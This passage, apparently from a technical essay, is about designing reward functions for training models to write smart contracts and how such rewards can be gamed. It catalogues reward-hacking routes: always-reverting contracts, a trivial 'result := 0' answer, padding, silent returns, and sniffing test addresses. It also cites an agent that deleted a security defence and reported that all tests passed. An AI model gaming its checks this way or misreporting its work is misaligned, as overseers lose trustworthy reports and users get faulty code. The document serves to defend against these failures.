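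For a vault, the corresponding statements would be that a withdrawal succeeds only if the user has enough credit, and that it succeeds whenever the user has enough credit. A vault that rejects all withdrawals satisfies the first but not the second.

Language models proposed the inputs and wrong results for the tests. The API fees for 58,256 tests of 5,002 programs came to about $250, or five cents a program. During training, the verifier took longer to run than the tests.

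### When the given specification is weak

Re:Form and SpecRL train models to write specifications for existing programs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, studied the opposite task of writing a program from a specification, which is closer to generating contracts. The model had 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, with 618 for training and 265 for validation.

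An answer scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Tan also gave zero to any answer that changed the preconditions or postconditions, contained `assume false`, or turned off verification with `{:verify false}`. The average score on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. At that peak, between 53% and 58% of the answers verified, depending on how many others earned partial credit for compiling.

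Tan then examined the answers to five validation tasks and found that the model was earning rewards without solving the intended problems. The postcondition for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only `result >= 0`, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. The program changed no clause and used no forbidden statement, and the verifier correctly accepted it. It is the Dafny counterpart of a frozen contract whose balances stay at zero.

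In another task, the program had to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The specification included a helper function with the complete formula, *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and required the result to equal the helper's output. The model called the helper. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program would give a user wrong answers, which it does whenever the right answer isn't zero. The farm program is correct, so the leaked formula only makes the task useless as a test of the model's ability.

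Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such answers. The weak specifications were part of the dataset, so a ban on changing the specification could not help.

Tan therefore filtered the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for how well the specification matched the problem, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. Not all the removed tasks have bad specifications, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

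Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. The average score on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. A larger model with 30 billion parameters solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks after training, up from 5.4% before, when allowed up to four attempts guided by the verifier's error messages. In the thesis's abstract, Tan attributes the increase from 9.7% to 31.1% to multi-turn training, but later acknowledges that the two runs also used different models and measures.

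### What carries over to contracts

Each of these bans targets a recognisable shortcut. An equivalent ban for contracts would give zero reward to any function that contains `require(false)`. The next table compares this ban with two measures of legitimate use. It assumes that a user has a credit of 3 tokens, the tests try to withdraw 1, 2 and 3 tokens, and the reference contract allows any withdrawal up to the user's credit.

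| Guard in `withdraw` | Ban on `require(false)` | Test withdrawals that succeed | Accepts every withdrawal the reference accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `require(false)` | Catches it | 0 of 3 | No |
| `require(amount > amount)` | Misses it | 0 of 3 | No |
| `require(amount < credit)` | Misses it | 2 of 3 | No |
| `require(amount <= credit)` | Allows it | 3 of 3 | Yes |

A longer list of patterns would catch `amount > amount`, but a model can write an impossible condition in endless ways. The solver behind the Certora Prover's vacuity checks can recognise impossible conditions in any form. It would still let `amount < credit` and an unnecessary owner check through, because both conditions can be met.

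The share of successful withdrawals is useful for training because it ranks partial failures. When every answer in a group restricts withdrawals too much, GRPO can favour the one that blocks the fewest. The comparison with the reference is stricter, but it gives all three faulty guards the same score. The share can serve as the main reward and the comparison as a final check. If a solver can't complete the comparison for a whole contract, a fuzzer can approximate it by sending the same calls to both contracts and looking for those that only the reference accepts.

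However, the reference has to be sound. If a deployed contract accepts an attack, a reward for accepting every call that contract accepts would penalise a guard that stops the attack. Re:Form's condition on postconditions has no simple equivalent here, because some calls should fail. Someone therefore has to remove illegitimate calls from the comparison, as Bobadilla and colleagues had to examine the past transactions that their guards rejected.

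The tests also need a trustworthy source of expected results. Huang and colleagues could get them by running the program, because the program was fixed and the model wrote only the specification. A model that generates contracts writes the program itself, so the expected results have to come from the written requirement or a reviewed reference. If they came from running a frozen contract, the tests would list a revert as the correct result of every withdrawal, and the contract would pass them all.

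Letting the model write its own specification causes the same problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a verified program then certifies "whatever the model chose to state". Its method therefore keeps the specification fixed and audits it. The audit is necessary because, in Tan's results, the cowbell specification was also fixed and still accepted a program that always returns zero.

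## A reward that checks liveness and coverage, and how it could be gamed

SpecRL and Re:Form lower a specification's reward when it leaves out legitimate inputs. A reward for writing contracts could likewise fall when a contract rejects calls it should accept. The reward below is an untested proposal that combines checks from the earlier sections. Each task needs a written requirement, a list of invariants, and a reviewed reference contract hidden from the model.

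### Three terms

The safety term *I* is 1 if the fuzzer breaks no invariant and the contract rejects every call on a list of forbidden ones. Otherwise it is 0.

The liveness term *L* is the share of legitimate scenarios that succeed. A scenario is a short sequence of calls that must work according to the requirement, together with the effect the calls must have. Each function needs at least one scenario for every role entitled to use it, such as a depositor withdrawing or an owner lifting a pause.

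The coverage term *V* is the share of the contract's statements that ran in a successful call. Ordinary coverage would also count statements that ran before a revert undid their effects.

In outline, the grader works like this:

```text
score(contract, task):
    if the contract does not compile: return 0

    passed = 0
    for each scenario in task.scenarios:
        deploy the contract on a new chain and fund the users
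        make the scenario's calls, each from the right user
        if every call succeeded and all balances are as expected:
            passed = passed + 1
    L = passed / number of scenarios

    I = 1
    for each call in task.forbidden:
        deploy again and make the legitimate calls that precede it
        if the forbidden call has any effect: I = 0
    if the fuzzer breaks an invariant: I = 0

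    V = statements run by successful calls / all statements
    return combine(I, L, V)
```

The reward can combine the terms in several ways, including a weighted sum, such as *R* = 0.5*I* + 0.3*L* + 0.2*V*, and a product, *R* = *I* × *L* × *V*.

### Scores for the vaults

The vault from the second section needs three scenarios. In each, the user deposits all 3 tokens and then withdraws nothing, 1 token or all 3, and the grader checks the user's wallet and credit. The only forbidden call is a withdrawal by a user who has deposited nothing, and it has no effect in any of the vaults.

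The scores assume a fuzzer that sends calls only from addresses someone can use, and that tries small amounts as well as large ones:

| Vault | *I* | *L* | *V* | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the fault | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gated | 1 | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Strict | 1 | 2/3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Paused | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accepts only amounts from 1 to 10 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
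| Repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Like the original, the vault that accepts only 1 to 10 fails the full withdrawal, so this scenario would expose the fault even if a cruder fuzzer never generated an input that passed the guard.

If the developer leaves out the full withdrawal, the strict vault passes both remaining scenarios, and its weighted sum rises to 0.98 and its product to 0.92. Both fall short of 1.00 only because the vault's guard makes one statement unreachable, the one that reduces an excessive withdrawal to the user's credit. If the model deletes that statement and its unnecessary check, the strict vault scores 1.00 on both measures, like the repaired vault, so the list of scenarios has to include the full withdrawal.

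The most useful scenarios are generally at the limits of what a user is allowed to do, such as a single bidder buying three avatars in the Akutars auction.

### Why a sum favours the frozen contract

Under the weighted sum, a permanently paused contract scores 0.5. Suppose a serious attempt scores 1.0 when it is entirely correct and 0.4, like the original vault, when it isn't. Serious attempts then beat the paused contract on average only if more than one in six are correct. If failed attempts score 0, for example because they don't compile, more than half must be correct.

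Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied rewards that add an easy goal, such as a short answer, to a hard one, such as a correct answer. They analysed a simplified version of GRPO, the training method described earlier, in which the model chooses between answers that pursue one goal or the other. They proved that if the reward treats both goals alike and the easy one is more reliable, training ends with answers that pursue the easy goal, whatever the starting point. In one calculated example, this happens even though 45% of answers initially pursue the hard goal and succeed 91% of the time, while only 5% pursue the easy goal.

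In their experiments, models rewarded for fast programs wrote programs that exit immediately and solve nothing. Lowering the weight of the easy goal delayed this but did not prevent it. In the weighted sum above, the safety term is the easy goal and has the largest weight.

*SecureCodeRL* also uses a summed reward, with 0.6 for passing tests and 0.4 for a clean security scan. Every program in its pilot evaluation passed the scan, so they all got the same security score. An empty Python file would presumably score 0.4 under this formula.

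### Why a product gives little early signal

The product is zero for the paused vault, but it is also zero for the original vault, which a one-line fix would make correct. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If 1% of a model's answers score above zero, a group of eight contains no such answer 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. *SecureCodeRL* reports the same problem with strict test rewards and uses partial credit instead.

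To remedy this, Li and colleagues give credit for the easy goal only when an answer also achieves the hard one. When the easy goal was brevity and the hard one was correctness, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

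For contracts, liveness is the hard goal, so a similar rule would multiply everything by *L*:

*R* = *L* × (0.3 + 0.5*I* + 0.2*V*)

This scaled sum gives the paused vault 0, the original vault 0.33, the gated vault 0.29, the strict vault 0.66 and the repaired vault 1. The next table shows what each formula would teach a model that wrote one paused vault and three copies of the original:

| Formula | Reward, paused | Reward, each original | Advantage, paused | Advantage, each original |
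|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.40 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled sum | 0 | 0.33 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The scaled sum gives a higher score to a contract with a known fault than to a frozen one. This is reasonable during training, because the model can learn to repair a working contract, but it would be a bad rule for deployment, because a contract that passes every scenario and breaks an invariant still scores 0.5. Before deployment, a developer should require both *I* = 1 and *L* = 1.

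Other recent work combines scores in ways that fall between the sum and the product. *CONCUR* (2026) caps each secondary score at the main score until the main score reaches one half. If liveness were the main score, the gated vault's weighted sum would fall from 0.68 to 0.33, and the strict vault's would stay at 0.88. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when the main reward is 0 or 1, multiplying by it is the same as a gate. With graded rewards, multiplication acts as a softer gate, and it did better than fixed thresholds in that paper's experiments. Since *L* is graded, this is some support for the scaled sum, although the experiments were about answer length.

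Any formula that produces a single number has another problem. *GDPO* (2026) shows that in a group of two answers, rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, so the training signal is the same whether the better answer is slightly better or much better. *GDPO* therefore normalises each part of the reward separately before adding them. This keeps more information, but Li and colleagues found that models can still drift towards the easy goal.

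### Planting faults to test the tests

All three terms depend on the developer's lists. If the invariants are too weak, *I* is also 1 for faulty contracts. Mutation testing measures this weakness by making small changes to a contract known to be correct and running the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it kills the mutant. If all tests pass, the mutant survives, and the tests would miss the same fault in a generated contract. According to the documentation of Mewt, a mutation tool that supports Solidity, coverage shows that a test ran a line but not that the test would fail if the line were wrong, which gives mutation testing an advantage.

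The repaired vault has six statements that move tokens or change the credit. Deleting them one at a time gives six mutants. In this table, conservation is the invariant that the wallet and the balance add up to 3, and the scenario is the full withdrawal with its checks on the wallet and the credit:

| Deleted statement | Solvency | Conservation | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wallet -= amount` in `deposit` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
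| `balance += amount` in `deposit` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `credit += amount` in `deposit` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `balance -= amount` in `withdraw` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `wallet += amount` in `withdraw` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `credit -= amount` in `withdraw` | Killed | Survives | Killed |

The solvency invariant, originally the vault's only test, kills two of the six. Adding the conservation invariant raises this to five. The remaining one takes the user's deposit without recording a credit. Neither invariant forbids this, but the full withdrawal exposes it.

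The proof in the first section implies that no list of invariants on stored state can kill a mutant that only tightens a guard. If the reference contract has `require(amount <= credit)` and a mutant has `require(amount < credit)`, only a scenario can distinguish them. The developer should therefore plant deleted statements and missing guards to test the invariants and the forbidden calls, and tightened guards to test the scenarios.

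Forge has included mutation testing since version 1.8.0. According to Foundry's *Mutation testing*, Forge first runs the tests on the unchanged contract and continues only if at least one passes and none fails. It then changes operators, assignments, `require` statements and other code, and calculates

mutation score = killed / (killed + survived)

Foundry describes the feature as an early version whose reports may still change. Surviving mutants don't make the command fail, so a developer who wants to enforce a minimum score has to read the score from the output and check it separately. The number of skipped mutants can also vary with the number of parallel workers. *Slither-mutate*, an experimental alternative, works with the same Forge tests.

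A score of 100% is not always possible. Foundry's sample output lists a surviving mutant in which `>` has become `>=`. Making the same change to `if (amount > credit) amount = credit` in the repaired vault produces a mutant that no test can kill, because when `amount` equals `credit`, the assignment leaves `amount` unchanged.

Mutation testing can also expose a frozen contract. If the developer deletes the same statements from the paused vault, no invariant fails, because the statements never run. But a killed mutant is harder to interpret when the mutation removes a guard. Removing the strict vault's guard breaks the solvency invariant because it exposes a fault in the line below, so the failure doesn't show that the vault would need the guard if that line were fixed.

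Testing 50 mutants of every generated contract would add 40,000 machine hours to the previous estimate of 800 for SmartCoder-R1, which assumed one minute of fuzzing per answer. At the same speed, testing 50 mutants of one reference contract takes under an hour, so the mutation score works better as a check on the tests before training than as a fourth term in the reward.

### Working functions that the fuzzer misses

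A fuzzer could also estimate liveness by counting a function as alive if any random call to it succeeds. This would require no scenarios, but it would mark some working functions as dead.

If each random call succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* calls all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 16,384, the number of calls in the first stablecoin test:

| Chance that one call succeeds | Chance that the fuzzer misses the function |
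|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 13 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% |

These figures assume that every call goes to the same function. If the fuzzer divides its 16,384 calls evenly among ten functions, a function with a 1 in 10,000 chance per call gets about 1,638 of them, and the fuzzer misses it 85% of the time. Even if each of ten such functions gets the full 16,384 calls, the fuzzer misses at least one of them 88% of the time.

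Calls in a real campaign are not independent either. A withdrawal can succeed only after a deposit, so successes tend to cluster, and a campaign is more likely to have no successes than the formula implies.

As with the canary on Morpho's `repay`, a function may work even if no call to it has succeeded. Before concluding that it can't, the grader should test it in a directed scenario with the right caller, funds, approvals and amounts. If the requirement guarantees that a call will succeed and it fails in that scenario, the contract is wrong, even if other calls succeed.

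When no scenario exists for a function, a symbolic search like Foundry's can look for a successful call. If it finds none, the grader should record the function as unknown unless the search was exhaustive. A person can then review the unknown function, or the developer can leave that task out of training.

### How much grading errors matter

A grader can reject good work by missing a working function, or accept bad work by giving full marks to a frozen contract. Experiments from 2026 suggest that accepting bad work is usually more harmful in training.

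In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, training took longer but reached almost the same accuracy. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed one model, which learned to answer in Chinese.

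Wrong acceptances did more damage. In one run the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model began to write Python-like code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added it to the start of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. The difference depended on the kind of answer that accompanied each word, and the initial error rate didn't predict it.

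Rejecting good work can still do lasting harm if it affects a whole class of tasks, because the model never gets a useful signal on those tasks. For example, if the grader's users have no ether, every function that requires a payment will appear dead, however well the model wrote it. Like the model that switched to Chinese, this model could also learn to avoid the rejection, in this case by leaving out the payment check.

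Natural errors may matter less. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a much larger set. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The wrong programs that passed the weak tests differed from task to task, and the models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. The main models had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

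*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find one and trigger it repeatedly. In one of the studies, which used a language model to judge answers, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A frozen function is more like an empty answer than like Zhang's wrong programs, because the same `require(false)` works on every task. The experiments above used arithmetic, mathematics and Python, so we don't know how quickly a model would find this shortcut in Solidity. But the similarity to an empty answer is a good reason to treat rewarding frozen contracts as a serious fault, even if the base model rarely writes them.

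### Returning without reverting

A model that loses reward for reverts can make its functions return silently instead. The mint counter in the stablecoin test would also have counted these silent returns as mints. Returning silently improves coverage too, since every statement up to the return has run in a successful call.

The scenarios prevent this by checking balances. They should read the balances from the token contract or the chain, because a generated vault could report a withdrawal that it never made. Someone also has to specify the effect of every function, including fees and rounding. A check that is too exact will reject contracts that round differently but correctly.

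Some specifications allow a function to reject a forbidden call by returning `false`, so the grader should check that the call has no effect rather than require a revert.

A contract can also pass the tests for forbidden calls by rejecting everything. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, found a similar problem in a test of checkers for structured data. One checker accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it had failed to read them. A rejection is more informative if a closely related legitimate call succeeds. For example, the grader can check that a user with a credit of 3 can withdraw 3 tokens, then check that another user can't. This roughly doubles the number of test calls.

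### Dummy functions and padding

If liveness were the share of a contract's own functions that can succeed, the gated vault would score 1/2. Adding eight empty functions would raise its score to 9/10, although users still couldn't withdraw. Taking the list of functions from the requirement removes the incentive to add empty ones. It also forces every answer to use the same function names and arguments, so the model has less freedom to design the contract. The fuzzer has to call any extra functions to find faults they introduce, so they need their own check.

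Coverage has the same weakness. Successful calls to the gated vault run 5 of its 12 statements. If the model adds 88 pointless statements to `deposit`, such as `uint x = 1;`, successful calls run 93 of 100 statements and *V* rises from 0.42 to 0.93.

A model can also raise coverage by deleting code that the tests rarely reach. An emergency exit that no scenario uses lowers *V*, so removing it increases the reward, even though users may need it.

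*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training models on programming work, finds coverage mainly useful for exploration. It describes systems that train a model to generate inputs for a fuzzer and reward it for reaching new code. Coverage is a reasonable reward there because the model can't change the program under test, but a model that writes contracts controls the code that coverage measures.

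To counter this, the developer could replace *V* with the share of outcomes on a fixed list, such as a partial withdrawal, a full withdrawal and a withdrawal after a pause. But the new term would measure nearly the same thing as *L*, and the developer would have to write a longer list. It is simpler to give coverage a weight of zero and use it only to guide the fuzzer. The developer would lose a warning about unreachable code, such as the dead statement in the strict vault, but could still read the coverage report during a final review.

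### Recognising the test

This guard lets through all three of Echidna's default senders, the highest of which is 0x30000:

```solidity
require(uint160(msg.sender) <= 0x30000);
```

Real addresses are effectively random 160-bit numbers, so the chance that one is this small is about 1 in 10⁴³. A vault with this guard in `withdraw` works under Echidna but rejects every real user. If the scenarios use the same addresses as Echidna, the vault gets the maximum score under all three formulas.

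A model could have learned these addresses from Echidna's documentation. It could also find a weakness without information about the tests, by using the reward to learn which answers succeed. Ray gave a simple search only the scores from deliberately faulty checkers, and in 94 of 100 mathematics trials the search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed.

The grader can randomly generate new addresses for each group of answers and fund them before the tests. It should use the same addresses for all answers in a group, so that differences in reward come from the contracts rather than luck. Amounts, times and the chain ID should vary too, since a contract could accept withdrawals only on its first day or only in the amounts used in the scenarios. Varied tests take longer to write, and their failures are harder to reproduce unless the grader saves the values it generated.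 Someone must also work out the correct result for every amount, by hand or by running the reference contract.

Keeping some tests hidden helps for the same reason. Ray compared two checkers on 20 short programs, of which 4 were correct. The checker with only visible tests, which also accepted printed text as a result, passed all 20. The one with hidden tests passed only the 4 correct programs. Hidden tests that never change lose some of this advantage in training, because the model is still scored on them thousands of times.

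### Removing guards that users need

Rewarding liveness encourages a model to write fewer guards. In the jar contract from the first section, only the owner can call `pause`. If a generated version leaves out `onlyOwner`, anyone can shut the contract down. The liveness scenario still passes because the owner can pause the contract, and the invariants pass because pausing moves no money.

Only a test in which a stranger makes the forbidden call to pause the jar exposes this. The developer can find missing tests of this kind by deleting each guard from the reference contract in turn and checking whether any test fails. If none does, that guard needs a new test. Filling these gaps may take many new tests, and the method covers only the guards that the reference already has.

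A faulty test can also lead a model to remove a protection. In an example from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a coding agent was asked to preserve a defence that resets a user's session identifier, so that an attacker who knows the old one can't take over the session. The researchers had altered a test so that it conflicted with the task. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

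Their tool, SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before an agent starts. It writes a formal specification from the task without seeing the tests, translates the tests separately, and uses the proof checker Lean to check whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved a conflict in 51.1% of the tasks that the researchers had altered, and wrongly reported a conflict in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks. It only handles functions whose behaviour can be described by their inputs and outputs, so it doesn't cover most contract functions, which change stored state.

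For contracts, running the reference through the whole grader is an easier check. If the reference passes every scenario, rejects every forbidden call and breaks no invariant, the tests can't conflict with one another. If it fails any of these checks, either the reference or a test is wrong, and training on that task should wait. This matters most when a language model writes the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair a weak test suite were defective and rejected the correct solution.

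### Testing the grader before training

A developer can test the grader on contracts whose correct ranking is already known. For the vault, these would include the six in the score table, a version that returns silently, one with padding, and one that detects Echidna's addresses. If any restricted vault scores as high as the repaired one, the grader has a weakness that the model could learn to exploit during training.

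Handwritten examples cover only the tricks that the developer has thought of. Zhang's study suggests also checking answers from the untrained model. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from that model and compared the results of the weak and strong tests. The tasks on which the weak tests made more mistakes were largely the ones on which they later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). For contracts, the developer could score 16 answers per task with the normal grader, then examine the high-scoring ones with a symbolic search or by hand.

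The answers change during training, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison. Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps restored most of the progress in runs that had levelled off, but they had to use it every second step in the run that had collapsed. A slow but thorough check on a small share of contracts may therefore correct minor errors in the grader, but the developer can't rely on it to fix a reward that favours frozen contracts.
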